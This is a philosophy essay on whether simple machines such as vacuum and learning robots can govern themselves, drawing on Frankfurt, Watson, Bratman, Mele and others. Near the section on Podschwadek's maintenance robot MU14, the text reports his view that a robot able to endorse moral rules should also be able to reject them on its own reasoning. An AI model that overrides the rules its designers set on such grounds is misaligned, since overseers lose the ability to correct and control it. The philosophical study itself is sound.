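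In Hooker's example, an owner asks her housework robot why it hasn't done the dishes. The robot answers that its joints are starting to rust and that water would make this worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust and advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot like this, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. He contrasts this with Dennett's view, which he takes to imply that a machine is a candidate for agency only once it is too complex to explain mechanistically. If Hooker is right, understanding how a simple machine works does not rule out its being an agent.

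The vacuum robot could give reasons too if each of its rules came with a line of text, such as "Battery at 18%, so heading for the dock". The explanation would be accurate, since the rule that moves the robot would also select the sentence. But if the owner asked why 18% was too low, the robot would have no answer. The rug robot could answer one more question because it stores the jams that led to its rule. Hooker's robot can connect rust, water and the mechanic's advice, which makes the conversation convincing. People run out of answers as well, so the difference seems to be one of degree, and it is unclear how many questions an agent must be able to answer.

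A machine could also give good reasons that had nothing to do with its behaviour. If the vacuum robot picked an excuse at random from a list of fifty whenever someone asked, some of its answers would fit by luck and might satisfy a visitor. We can catch this in a simple machine by comparing its answer with the rule that moved it. The comparison is much harder to make in a large language model, although the model is far better at conversation. So besides what a machine says about its reasons, we need to know whether those reasons had any part in what it did.

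Hooker adds the strict condition that the reasons must be coherent. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. Hooker argues that she is committed to everyone's lying for the same reason, but if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient. This makes her reason incoherent, so on his view the lie is mere behaviour and not an action. It follows that every genuine action is ethical, and that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical too. This is hard to accept as an account of self-government, because a successful con man lies for a living and still seems to run his own life.

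### Borrowed judgement

We can easily improve the vacuum robot's score by giving it a pause button and a new first rule: "If someone has pressed pause, stop the motors." Whenever a resident notices the sleeping child, the wet paint or the earring in time, she presses the button and the robot stops. With an attentive resident at home, it now stops for all ten reasons. But for five of them, the only relevant thing the robot registers is the button, and it is the resident who recognizes the reason to stop.

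Gudmunsen discusses a far more sophisticated machine with a similar weakness. His imaginary Moral Decision Machine has a database of moral decisions that people have made over several centuries and the circumstances of each. When it faces a decision, it looks for a past case that is identical in every relevant respect and does what the person did. In a hostage negotiation, it would find a similar siege and act as the negotiator acted, then switch to another case if events stopped matching the first. Gudmunsen thinks this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do. But he denies that it is a moral agent, because it depends entirely on moral deference, which means treating someone else's moral judgement as settling the question.

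Many philosophers find moral deference troubling even in people. In an example by Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she accepts a trusted friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Most people would see nothing odd in her taking the friend's word for the time of a train. Hills thinks the trouble is that Eleanor does not understand why eating meat is wrong, and so might fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. Other philosophers point out that it is difficult to know whose moral judgement to trust. Gudmunsen thinks neither explanation counts against his machine, since it responds to the full range of moral reasons and the people it copies know more about morality than it does. He relies instead on Andreas Mogensen's explanation, which is that our moral beliefs should express who we are. The Moral Decision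 Machine's actions do not come from any values of its own, so if Mogensen is right, it is not autonomous.

This leads Gudmunsen to his main claim about machines. A machine might respond well to moral reasons, and a machine might be autonomous, but he argues that no existing machine is both. The ways in which engineers usually make machines sensitive to moral reasons rely on human judgement, and he thinks this takes away their autonomy. He extends the point to systems that learn from human feedback and, more tentatively, to those that learn from human text. (He also has a separate argument that being designed usually undermines autonomy.)

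His argument needs a limit, because people also learn most of their moral views from others. It seems to hold only for agents that can do nothing but follow the views they were given. A daughter who grew up with her father's views on honesty can later decide that he was too strict, but the Moral Decision Machine has no moral views of its own that could conflict with its database. Similarly, nothing in the robot with the pause button could count as a reason to ignore the button.

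### How wide a range is enough?

Any minimum range of reasons can look arbitrary. If five out of ten is too few, why would six or seven be enough? Reasons are also hard to count because they have no natural unit. The table lists low battery as one reason, but we could also count each reading from 20% down to 0% as a separate reason, which would add twenty more without the robot changing at all. This may be why Fischer and Ravizza look for a pattern instead of a number. They admit that how regular the pattern has to be is a matter of judgement.

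Coates and Swenson reply that responsiveness comes in degrees. They imagine that Marcia has promised to collect you from the airport but stays at home because she is depressed. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Both would have left the house for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet the minimum for responsiveness. But Thomas is more to blame, because a smaller change in the situation would have got him to go. Coates and Swenson still need a minimum, but its exact level matters less.

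The comparison of Marcia and Thomas also shows that the vacuum robot's main failing does not depend on a cut-off. Marcia needs a stronger reason than Thomas does, but some reason would move her. The robot would not stop however distressed the child became, because nothing in its mechanism varies with the child's distress.

Todd and Tognazzini conclude that an agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that is actually present, as well as a suitable range of reasons in general. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see this about yours. His overall pattern of recognition may be good enough for Fischer and Ravizza, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you when he could not recognise the reason against it. On this view, we would have to judge the vacuum robot case by case.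 It would pass at the top of the stairs and fail outside the child's bedroom. This may be sensible for blame, since we blame people for particular actions, but it would be strange to say that the robot governs itself in one place and not in the other.

The second objection is that a programmer could make a simple machine pass the test by adding rules. She could fit it with a microphone and a camera and write one rule for the child, one for the earring, and so on. If the test only requires the right behaviour across many situations, a machine with enough rules would pass, but following a list of rules does not look like self-government.

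A list works less well when several reasons apply at once, and the ten reasons in the table can occur in 1,024 combinations. The vacuum robot follows only the highest rule that applies, so two weaker reasons can never outweigh a stronger one. A better program could give every reason a weight and still fit on a page. Suppose the sleeping child counts 6 for stopping, while mud on the carpet counts 3 and guests at the door count 4 for carrying on. The robot continues because the weights for carrying on add up to 7, although it would have stopped if only the mud or only the guests had counted against the child.

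Fixed weights fail if one reason can change what another counts for. Noise is normally a reason to stop when a child is asleep, but if she has slept through her alarm and is late for school, it becomes a reason to carry on. A programmer can write in a few such exceptions. But if any combination of reasons could matter in its own way, ten reasons would require 1,024 separate entries and twenty would require more than a million, and the machine would no longer be simple. Gudmunsen discusses a similar argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They hold that morality can't be captured in a set of universal rules that a person with no moral education could apply. If that is right, a program on a page or two might handle batteries and stairs very well, but it would never respond to moral reasons as widely as people do.

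The Moral Decision Machine avoids this problem by copying people, and it is in effect the longest list of all. Gudmunsen would say that it responds well enough and fails only because it defers. But even a list this long might fail Fischer and Ravizza's test if its entries do not fit together. Gudmunsen concedes that the machine could copy a patient negotiator one moment and an aggressive one the next, which he regards as erratic but not incompetent. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer, however, is supposed to make sense of the answers in light of the agent's own values, and a machine that copies thousands of people has no single set of values.

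### Responding to one's own reasoning

Christman and Mele's test requires only that an agent can adjust her motives by her own reasoning, not that she responds to a wide range of reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, an agent who endorses a motive on this view implicitly claims that her reasoning supports it. She must also often be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to.

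A simple machine can respond to reasons to a small degree. Suppose a cleaning robot has two goals, to keep the house clean and to clean the hall rug, and ranks the first higher. It also has beliefs, in a thin sense, that cleaning the rug jams the brush and that a jammed brush stops all cleaning. Using a general rule that if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C, the robot infers that cleaning the rug would defeat its more important goal, so it drops the rug goal. If someone fits a stronger brush and removes the belief about jamming, the conclusion no longer follows, and the robot restores the goal.

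The designer of the earlier rug robot wrote a response specifically for jams. This robot's rule works on any goals and beliefs of the same form, so the robot can reach conclusions that the designer never considered. The program is still short, but it adjusts the robot's goals based on what else the robot stores, which the vacuum robot cannot do.

However, it cannot revise its ranking of the two goals or its rule for drawing conclusions. On Christman and Mele's view, this is a serious gap because the designer still controls both. Adding a standard for revising the ranking would not solve the problem, because the designer would set that standard too, as with the threshold in the rug robot's nightly review.

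When an attentive resident is home, the pause-button robot stops for every reason in the table, but it assesses none of its goals. The reasoning robot would vacuum past the sleeping child every night, but it can give up a goal because of what it has worked out for itself. Although most people would rather have the pause-button robot in the house, this ability brings the reasoning robot closer to governing itself.

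## Can a simple machine endorse its own motives?

The reasoning robot can drop a goal that gets in the way of a more important one, but that doesn't mean it endorses the goals it keeps. A smoker may reason well about where to buy cigarettes at midnight and still wish the craving did not move her. On coherence accounts, she does not endorse the craving.

### Wanting to want

The best-known account of endorsement comes from Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. First-order desires are desires to do things, such as take a drug or finish a piece of work, and second-order desires are desires about one's own desires. An agent's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular desire be one's will. Someone who wants her wish to concentrate on her work to win out over her wish to read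 the news has a second-order volition. Not all second-order desires are volitions. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting it to move him to take the drug.

Frankfurt calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He includes animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton does not care which of its desires moves it, but it may be intelligent and deliberate at length about how to get what it wants. The map learner's ability to plan would therefore not make it more than a wanton.

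Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for it, because he has made this will his own.

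In a 1988 book, Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines it similarly but adds that the agent must be able to act on the desires she endorses. Dworkin's definition is more demanding than Frankfurt's in requiring that the reflection be critical, since Frankfurt allows people to form their second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought. But it is also easier to meet in one way, because it requires only a capacity, as Korsgaard's does.

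### A robot with two levels

A programmer can write something like Frankfurt's hierarchy in a few minutes. Suppose she replaces the vacuum robot's ten rules with a cleaning drive weighted 0.6 and a docking drive weighted 0.4. The robot multiplies each weight by the urgency of the task and acts on the drive with the higher score. The urgency of cleaning is the amount of dirt the robot senses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the urgency of docking is the fraction of the battery that is empty. So far, the robot is at best what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because it has no preference about which drive it acts on.

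She now adds a stored standard, "At 25% charge or less, do not clean", and a second-level rule. The rule checks both drives against the standard. If a drive would break the standard, the rule halves that drive's weight until the battery is full again.

Say the robot is on a dirty carpet, with a dirt reading of 0.8, when its charge falls to 25%:

cleaning: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

docking: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

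Cleaning has the higher score, but it would break the standard, so the second-level rule halves cleaning's weight to 0.3. Its score drops to 0.24, below docking's 0.30, and the robot turns towards the dock.

The rule seems to fit the wording of Frankfurt's definition, since it concerns which drive moves the robot. We can even build versions of his three addicts. A robot has the structure of the unwilling addict if a fault stops its cleaning weight from falling below 0.5. Cleaning still scores 0.40, so the robot keeps going until its battery is flat, although its second-level rule is set against this. Removing the standard and the rule gives us the wanton. For the willing addict, we keep the fault, change the standard to "Do not leave visible dirt", and add a line that raises the cleaning weight if it ever drops.

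It is much less clear that any of these robots endorses anything. A heating timer that lowers a thermostat's target temperature at night also controls a controller, but nobody thinks the timer disapproves of the higher temperature. The programmer could also get exactly the same behaviour with only one level, by writing "From 25% charge until the battery is full, count cleaning at 0.3", so nobody watching the robot could tell which program it was running.

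Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, finds a similar problem with people. Dennett argued that competing descriptions of someone's beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard to say what behaviour would be evidence of a second-order state. Asking people may not help much, because psychological research indicates that they lack introspective access to their own mental processes. We can read a simple machine's program, but we find only one stored number that changes another.

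### Why a higher level is not enough

The two-level robot creates a dilemma for anyone who explains self-government by hierarchy. If the right hierarchy is enough, a few lines of code govern themselves, which hardly anyone will accept. If self-government also requires something the robot lacks, then that missing feature, not the hierarchy, distinguishes a self-governing agent from the robot.

Frankfurt could reply that the robot has no desires of any order. He uses "want" very broadly, so that people can want things without feeling or noticing it, but a number in a memory chip may still not qualify. This reply avoids calling the robot autonomous, but we then need to know what makes a state a desire about a desire, if the robot's second-level rule is not one. Frankfurt says that only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will and so form second-order volitions. The robot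 is not critically aware of anything, but in that case the lack of awareness explains why it is not autonomous.

The hierarchy could still be necessary for endorsing a motive. The unwilling addict plausibly needs some attitude towards his craving to count as unwilling. But the robot example casts doubt on the stronger claim that endorsing a motive consists in having a higher-order desire in its favour.

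Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, reached much the same conclusion without mentioning machines. He asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. These are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires, and she may not care which wins. For example, suppose the robot's programmer adds the line "If the dirt reading stays above 0.7 for an hour, lower the standard from 25% to 15%". The standard can now weaken the cleaning drive, and the dirt that feeds the cleaning drive can weaken the standard. Nothing in the program settles which is higher. The standard had seemed to have more authority only because it changed other things without being changed itself.

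*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) objects that hierarchical accounts confuse the desires that are actually a person's own with those she ought to have to be free. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to get drunk did not move her, yet that desire may be a central part of who she is, so disapproving of a motive is not enough to disown it. Likewise, the cleaning drive is still the robot's own after the second-level rule has halved its weight.

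If a second-order desire needs backing, a third-order desire might provide it, but then that desire needs backing too. Frankfurt accepted that the series has no theoretical limit, but he thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. She would do so by identifying with a first-order desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson replied that calling the commitment decisive only amounts to saying that the series will stop. Frankfurt later compared such a person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she is confident that more checks would give the same answer.

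The comparison with the sum helps, but only for an agent that can have doubts. The two-level robot's commitment to its standard is as decisive as a commitment could be, because the program ends there and nothing in it could raise a question. Adding more orders would also be easy, since a single recursive line lets a program approve its standard, approve that approval, and so on for as long as the computer runs. But someone who doubted that the robot endorsed docking would be unlikely to change her mind if it had a thousand levels instead of two.

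According to *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), defenders of hierarchy have answered the regress in two ways. Dworkin, Christman and Mele give a procedural answer, based on how a person arrives at her attitudes. Frankfurt and Bratman give a structural answer, based on something in her present organisation that makes certain attitudes represent her point of view. We can try adding structural features to the robot without changing its past.

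### What could give a motive authority?

Watson thought that evaluative judgements could explain what it is to endorse a motive. A squash player who is losing badly may desire to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without valuing it, because he sees nothing good about doing so. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. She is free to the extent that she can translate her values into action. People mostly ask themselves which course of action is worth taking, and if they come to want a particular desire to win, it is because they have already answered that question. A person cannot reject all her values at once, because she can reject some only by relying on others.

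A simple machine can also have two systems that conflict. If the map learner calculates the best move but makes a random one every tenth time, its move will sometimes differ from the one it calculated. Watson even remarks that a kleptomaniac's desires to steal may arise at random. But the map learner reasons only in the sense Watson takes from Hume, in which reason accepts the initial values of outcomes as given and works out which action has the highest expected value. Watson prefers Plato's view, on which reason also determines what is valuable. The map learner takes the reward of 10 in the corner as given and never judges whether reaching the corner is worth anything.

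Watson admits that the difference between valuing and wanting is hard to state in terms of behaviour. He describes a person's values as the ends and principles that, in a cool and honest moment, she would say define a good and defensible life. A machine would need far more than a second list of numbers to have values in this sense. The description may also be too demanding for people, and in 1987 Watson conceded that he had tied valuing too closely to judging something best. A man may wholeheartedly spend the weekend restoring an old motorbike while thinking that he could be doing something better.

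Frankfurt's later work turned to caring and, as Scanlon describes it, asked whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes. To care about something, on this view, is roughly to want it, to want to go on wanting it, and to be disposed to keep the desire alive if it weakens. The robot modelled on the willing addict already has something like this disposition in its rule that restores its cleaning weight. Frankfurt also explained wholeheartedness partly as satisfaction, that is, having no interest in changing one's attitudes. The robot would meet this condition automatically, since it has no interest in changing anything. Frankfurt saw this risk and added that the satisfaction must come from the person's understanding of her own condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other versions of the view that treat caring as a fairly stable network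 of emotions. A father who cares about his daughter is anxious when she is ill and relieved when she recovers. If caring requires emotions of this kind, the three simple machines do not care about anything, and adding a second level would not change that.

David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent could not disown. He thought that when a person reviews her desires and then decides, some motive must drive the review itself. He proposed that this motive is the desire to act intelligibly, that is, to do what makes sense to oneself. When an agent forms an idea of what she is about to do, this desire adds to her motivation to do it. If she examines the desire, she is trying to understand herself, so it is still moving her. This is a better place for the regress to stop than the end of a program.

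A single rule could give the two-level robot a crude copy of Velleman's motive. After displaying a message such as "About to dock", the robot would add 0.1 to the score of the action it had announced. In the example above, docking's score would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, making the robot more likely to dock. But the robot would add the same bonus if it announced something absurd, such as driving on and off the dock all afternoon. Velleman's agent finds some actions more intelligible than others because she understands how they fit with her other desires, beliefs and habits. The account also faces a difficulty with people, since an addict who has relapsed every winter may find his next relapse intelligible and still hate it.

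Most of these proposals also seem to require some representation of oneself. The unwilling addict, for example, doesn't want his own craving to determine what he does. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was making the mess. He had known that some shopper was making a mess, but only the thought that it was him made him stop and look in his own trolley. Similarly, if two vacuum robots share a list of drive weights, each must identify its own entry to avoid adjusting the wrong one. A serial number is enough for a robot to pick itself out, but not to give it a point of view on itself.

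### Building a creature stage by stage

Michael Bratman looks for a series of capacities rather than a single ingredient. He imagines a simple creature, finds a problem it cannot solve, gives it a capacity that solves the problem, and repeats this until the creature resembles a person. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he traces the method to the philosopher Paul Grice. The stages below follow Bratman's sequence, which the philosophy blog Villa Speranza (2025) retells with small changes. The last column gives the closest counterpart in a simple machine.

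| Stage | What the creature can do | Simple counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Desires | Act on its strongest desire | The robot with two drives |
| 2. Considered desires | Drop desires that do not survive thinking about them | The reasoning robot |
| 3. Weighing | Deliberate about ends for and against an action | A program that adds up weights |
| 4. Plans | Settle now what it will do later | A cleaning timetable |
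| 5. Stable plans | Resist temptations it would later regret | A check on future scores |
| 6. Higher-order desires | Want certain desires to move it | The two-level robot |
| 7. Higher-order policies | Commit itself over time to being moved by certain desires | A rule about drives that the robot adopts and keeps |
| 8. Self-governing policies | Treat certain desires as justifying its actions | Doubtful |

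The fifth stage takes only a little arithmetic, though it looks like a big step for a machine. In Villa Speranza's example, a creature plans to exercise every day, but each day it would rather skip that day and exercise on all the others. By evening it wishes it had stuck to the plan.

A robot can have the same problem. Suppose it loses 4 points when it does a deep clean and gains 6 the next morning, and its program counts gains and losses at half their value unless they are happening now. On Monday, a deep clean on Tuesday night is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot plans it. On Tuesday night the loss counts in full, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the robot would rather skip it. On Wednesday morning the gain counts in full and the total is 6 − 2 = 4. If the program calculates Wednesday's total in advance and keeps to any plan for which it is above zero, the robot will resist the temptation to skip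 the clean. Wednesday's total stands in for regret, which the robot presumably does not feel.

Watson's objection applies to the creature at the sixth stage, since its higher-order desires are just more desires. Bratman responds by replacing them with policies. On a broadly Lockean view, someone remains the same person over time through connections between her earlier and later states, as when she remembers a promise or carries out an intention she formed last year. Policies about desires help to create and maintain these connections, so they have a better claim than a passing desire to represent the person who persists. *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that control by such intentions is a good candidate for control by the agent herself. Not every intention qualifies, because someone can form an intention out of weakness and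 feel alienated from what she then does.

The two-level robot's standard also lasts, but that isn't enough. Bratman's point concerns decisions that guide later decisions, and the robot never decided on its standard. The rug robot comes closer, since it adopted its own rule and keeps testing it. If the rule were "Give cleaning no weight near the hall rug", it would concern a drive and look much like a higher-order policy. So a program one or two pages long can probably reach the seventh stage, at least in form.

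A simple machine can endorse its own motives more easily than a person can. According to Millgram, Bratman and several other philosophers share the ideal of a creature that has brought its goals, judgements and guidelines into one consistent pattern and acts on it. People have to work at this because their ambitions and loyalties conflict, whereas a robot with two drives and one rule has very little to integrate.

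At the eighth and final stage, the creature has policies about which desires to treat as reasons. These differ from policies about which desires should move it. A man might have a policy of letting his anger at his brother drive him through a hard run every evening, but no policy of treating the anger as a justification, so he gives it no weight when he decides whether to invite his brother to dinner. A creature at this stage can commit itself to being moved by a desire because it treats the desire as justifying what it does. Bratman thinks one important kind of valuing consists partly in having such policies.

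Self-government enters his sequence at this step, which is also where a simple machine's progress becomes doubtful. The cleaning weight of 0.6 determines how strongly the robot tends to clean, but no other number represents how far cleaning is justified. The programmer could add one and make the weight depend on it, but the new number would only push the robot towards cleaning indirectly.

Bratman would say that treating something as a reason means giving it a certain role in deliberation. If adding up weights is deliberation, perhaps the robot can reach the last stage. If it isn't, we need to know what else deliberation involves. We can't learn this from Bratman's construction, because it starts with a creature that already has beliefs and desires, and sceptics about simple machines deny that the robot has reached even that first stage.

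### A model of endorsement for robots

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, applies the idea of a hierarchy directly to artificial agents. He denies that autonomous vacuum cleaners are autonomous in the philosophical sense, because they cannot reflect on their programming and decide to act differently for good reasons. His model describes an imaginary maintenance robot, MU14, that can. A drunk colleague called Frank refuses to let MU14 through a doorway, and the robot considers using its built-in taser. It has three beliefs:

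- A: Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
- B: Tasering Frank would be morally wrong in these circumstances.
- C: It is good to accept B as a justified assessment of A.

MU14 endorses the moral rule because it holds belief C. A belief that it would be punished for tasering Frank would not be enough, because that belief would be on the same level as B and would give the robot only an instrumental reason to leave him alone.

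We can build this pattern into the vacuum robot with three entries: A is "cleaning now would remove dirt", B is "cleaning at 25% charge is against the rules", and C is "B is a good rule". C matters only if the robot could come to reject it. If the designer has permanently set C to "true", deleting it would not change what the robot does.

Podschwadek agrees that this possibility is essential. MU14's original wish to follow moral rules must not be hard-wired, and a robot that can endorse these rules can also reject them. He thinks it might have good reasons to reject them, since moral rules sometimes conflict and fail to cover many situations. A robot that had to follow the rules regardless of its own conclusions would be good only in the way that a sharp knife is good, and would deserve no praise. His point about praise concerns morality, but it seems to hold for self-government too.

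The model does not end the regress, because we can still ask why MU14 accepts C. Podschwadek considers a slightly different objection, that most people rarely reason on three levels. He replies that people who usually act from habit can still come to question the rules they learned as children and change what they do. This reply is closer to Dworkin's theory than to Frankfurt's original one. It also makes the number of levels less important than the ability to revise what is on them.

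The model has other limits. It is a thought experiment, and Podschwadek takes no position on whether anyone will build such a machine. He assumes that its reasoning would be fairly similar to ours. He grants that MU14 needs some further state to move it to act on its beliefs, but does not specify that state. MU14's beliefs are complex information structures that play the same role as beliefs do in people, whereas the vacuum robot's three entries do not play that role.

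We could still make entry C revisable. Suppose the vacuum robot changes C to "false" and deletes the charging rule once the rule has left the hall dirty on ten evenings. It would then reject one of its own rules for a reason it had recorded. But it couldn't question the figure of ten, just as the rug robot couldn't question its threshold of three. To do that, it would have to compare the rule with other things it believes and values, and it stores almost nothing else.

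## How does a simple machine differ from a hypnotised person?

Someone who acts on a hypnotist's suggestion seems to be carrying out another person's wishes, and so does a vacuum robot. But the hypnotised person had wishes of her own before she was hypnotised. Whether this makes the robot more or less autonomous than she is depends on why taking over a person's mind undermines her autonomy.

### Ann and Beth

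Alfred Mele published the best-known case in 1995, and Hakli and Mäkelä quote it at length in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, and she has refined these values through years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any of her own that compete with them. Beth now loves her long days at the office. She approves of her life when she reflects on it, and would change her mind only in circumstances where Ann would too.

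Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. But Beth passes the tests of present endorsement. She wants her love of philosophy to move her, as Frankfurt's hierarchy requires, and she judges the work worth doing, as Watson requires. She still responds to reasons, since she would leave the office in a fire and drop a refuted argument. These tests must give her and Ann the same result. Fischer and Ravizza could fail Beth at first because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism the brainwashers left her with, but she might well do so within a month.

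### What bypassing explains

Bypassing someone's capacity to assess her attitudes means changing those attitudes without her using that capacity. If the dean had tried to persuade Beth to work harder, she could have weighed his arguments and rejected them. The brainwashing worked regardless of what she thought of Ann's values, and the brainwashers could presumably have given her a passion for stamp collecting just as easily.

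This explains why Beth's case differs from Ann's even though they now value the same things. It also explains why outside influence is not in itself the problem, since a good argument is an outside influence too. If Beth had thought the matter over and hired the brainwashers herself, we would probably judge her differently, because she would have assessed the change before it happened.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells the case with a dean who hypnotises Beth. He suggests a different explanation, that autonomy is partly a matter of proper relations between people, which the dean violated. That seems right about the dean, but it cannot fully explain Beth's loss of autonomy. If a lightning strike had rearranged her values in the same way, nobody would have violated anything, yet the new values would seem just as alien to the life she had worked out for herself. Mele's account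 covers the lightning case because it does not require an agent behind the change.

However, bypassing is too common to destroy autonomy whenever it occurs. People come to like a brand of soap because of a jingle, or hills because they grew up among them, without assessing either preference. Beth's case is worse because the bypassing was more extensive. Someone influenced by the jingle still has other values, such as thrift, that could lead him to buy a cheaper soap. Beth's brainwashers removed the values that might have led her to object.

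Frankfurt would have rejected Mele's verdict, since he set no historical condition on autonomy. On his view, the dean wronged the earlier Beth, but the present Beth runs her own life. This becomes more plausible with time. After twenty years, Beth may have written three books and turned down an easier job, and it would be odd to tell her that the career was never hers. Mele's defenders can reply that whenever she reconsidered her life, she used standards the brainwashers had installed. But unlike the rug robot, Beth can question her standards. If she does and still keeps them, the case against her autonomy seems to weaken.

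### Nobody to override

Beth had values and would have objected, so the dean had to override them. The vacuum robot had no values to override when its designer wrote its ten rules. It may therefore seem less heteronomous than Beth, "heteronomy" being Kant's word for the opposite of autonomy, government by something other than oneself. The robot's rules are the only ones it has ever had, so they might seem to be its own in a way that Beth's new values are not.

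An occupied country has lost its self-rule. An uninhabited island administered by a distant ministry has lost nothing, but it does not rule itself either. Beth is like the occupied country, because she had a self that was overridden. The robot is like the island, since it never had a self to override and so has no self to govern.

Even whether the robot is less heteronomous than Beth depends on what heteronomy means. If it means that someone else's will has displaced the agent's own, the robot is not heteronomous, but neither is a stone. If it means that something other than the agent determines what the agent does, the robot is more heteronomous than Beth, because the designer determined everything about how it responds, while the dean left Beth her memories, her skills and her ability to follow an argument.

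The reply about the missing self is limited because it assumes that a simple machine has no standpoint at all. In the version of the vacuum robot that checks each new rule against a stored standard, a technician can literally bypass the check by writing a rule directly into memory. But a thief who gets round the passcode on a phone also bypasses a check, and nobody would say that the phone has lost its autonomy. A bypass threatens self-government only if the capacity it avoids belongs to the agent and can assess what the change is worth. The robot's check can't assess this, because it only looks for a conflict with one stored sentence.

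The reasoning robot is a better candidate, because it ranks a clean house above a clean rug. If a technician deletes its belief that a jammed brush stops all cleaning, the robot goes back to the rug, jams its brush and leaves the house dirty. This outcome is worse by the robot's own ranking, just as Beth's new life is worse by the values she used to hold. But the ranking is at most a very thin standpoint, since it consists of two goals in an order that the robot cannot question. The robot therefore has very little that could govern its actions, and very little that manipulation could take away. A machine with a richer standpoint could be more autonomous, but it could also lose more to a manipulator.

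### Reprogramming the grid learner

A machine that learns may look more like Beth, because it has a history of learning that somebody could undo. Suppose the grid learner has trained for a few thousand runs and reliably heads for the top right-hand corner. Overnight, a technician replaces its 64 numbers with those of another machine that learned to reach the bottom left-hand corner. In the morning, the learner heads for the bottom left.

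It does not keep this up, because the technician has left its reward alone. The copied number for the last move into the bottom left-hand corner is 10. In this machine, that move earns −1 and does not end the run. The numbers for moves out of the corner are all zero, because the other machine's runs ended there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first arrival changes the 10 to

10 + 0.5 × (−1 − 10) = 4.5

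Over many runs the false numbers wear away, and the learner finds its old corner again.

The learner would gradually replace the numbers from its own trials in the same way if the designer moved the reward, so this is not a sign that something like the old Beth has survived and is resisting. It stores no record of which numbers came from its own trials and which from the technician. To make the change permanent, the technician only has to move the reward to the bottom left as well. Nothing in the learner would then restore the old numbers, and this is the closest it comes to Beth's situation.

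Even so, it is hard to say what the technician bypassed, because the learner never assessed its old numbers either. The update rule changed them whenever a reward arrived. Bales mentions in a footnote that changing an AI system's desires during training might count as brainwashing, but sets the issue aside. For this learner, at least, training and tampering differ in whether the numbers reflect what actually happens on the board, not in whether the learner assessed the change. A technician could even give the learner more accurate numbers than its own trials had, by copying them from a better-trained machine with the same goal.

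Mele points out that a creator who makes an agent with its values already in place does not bypass its capacities, since the agent had none at the time. He extends this to agents that already exist but cannot yet control their mental lives. That seems to include the grid learner, even after thousands of runs, so on this view reprogramming it is more like building it again than like brainwashing it. Reprogramming does lose something. On van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account of agency, for example, it matters that the old numbers came from this particular machine's experience. But wiping a diary also destroys a record of experience, and that does not take away a person's self-government unless she was using the diary to run her life.

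### What happens under hypnosis

Bales's dean can replace a person's whole outlook by hypnosis. Experiments suggest that a real hypnotist has much less power.

In 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of a dish of acid with their bare fingers, and throw acid in an assistant's face. The tasks looked extremely dangerous, but the experimenters had secretly made them safe. Five of the six hypnotised subjects complied, as did all six subjects who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The hypnotised subjects' compliance therefore isn't proof that hypnosis can override a person's judgement. Afterwards, subjects explained that they had felt sure the experimenters would not let anyone get hurt.

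With only six people in each group, the study cannot rule out that hypnosis affects such acts. But people whose judgement was intact complied at least as often as hypnotised people, so compliance under hypnosis is weak evidence of an overridden will. Those with intact judgement appear to have concluded, correctly, that a university laboratory would not blind its own assistant.

Hypnosis involves more than pretence, though. In 1968 Orne, Peter Sheehan and Evans suggested to hypnotised subjects that they would touch their foreheads whenever they heard the word "experiment". Some still did so when a secretary used the word outside the session, while people who had been faking hypnosis generally stopped once they thought nobody was testing them.

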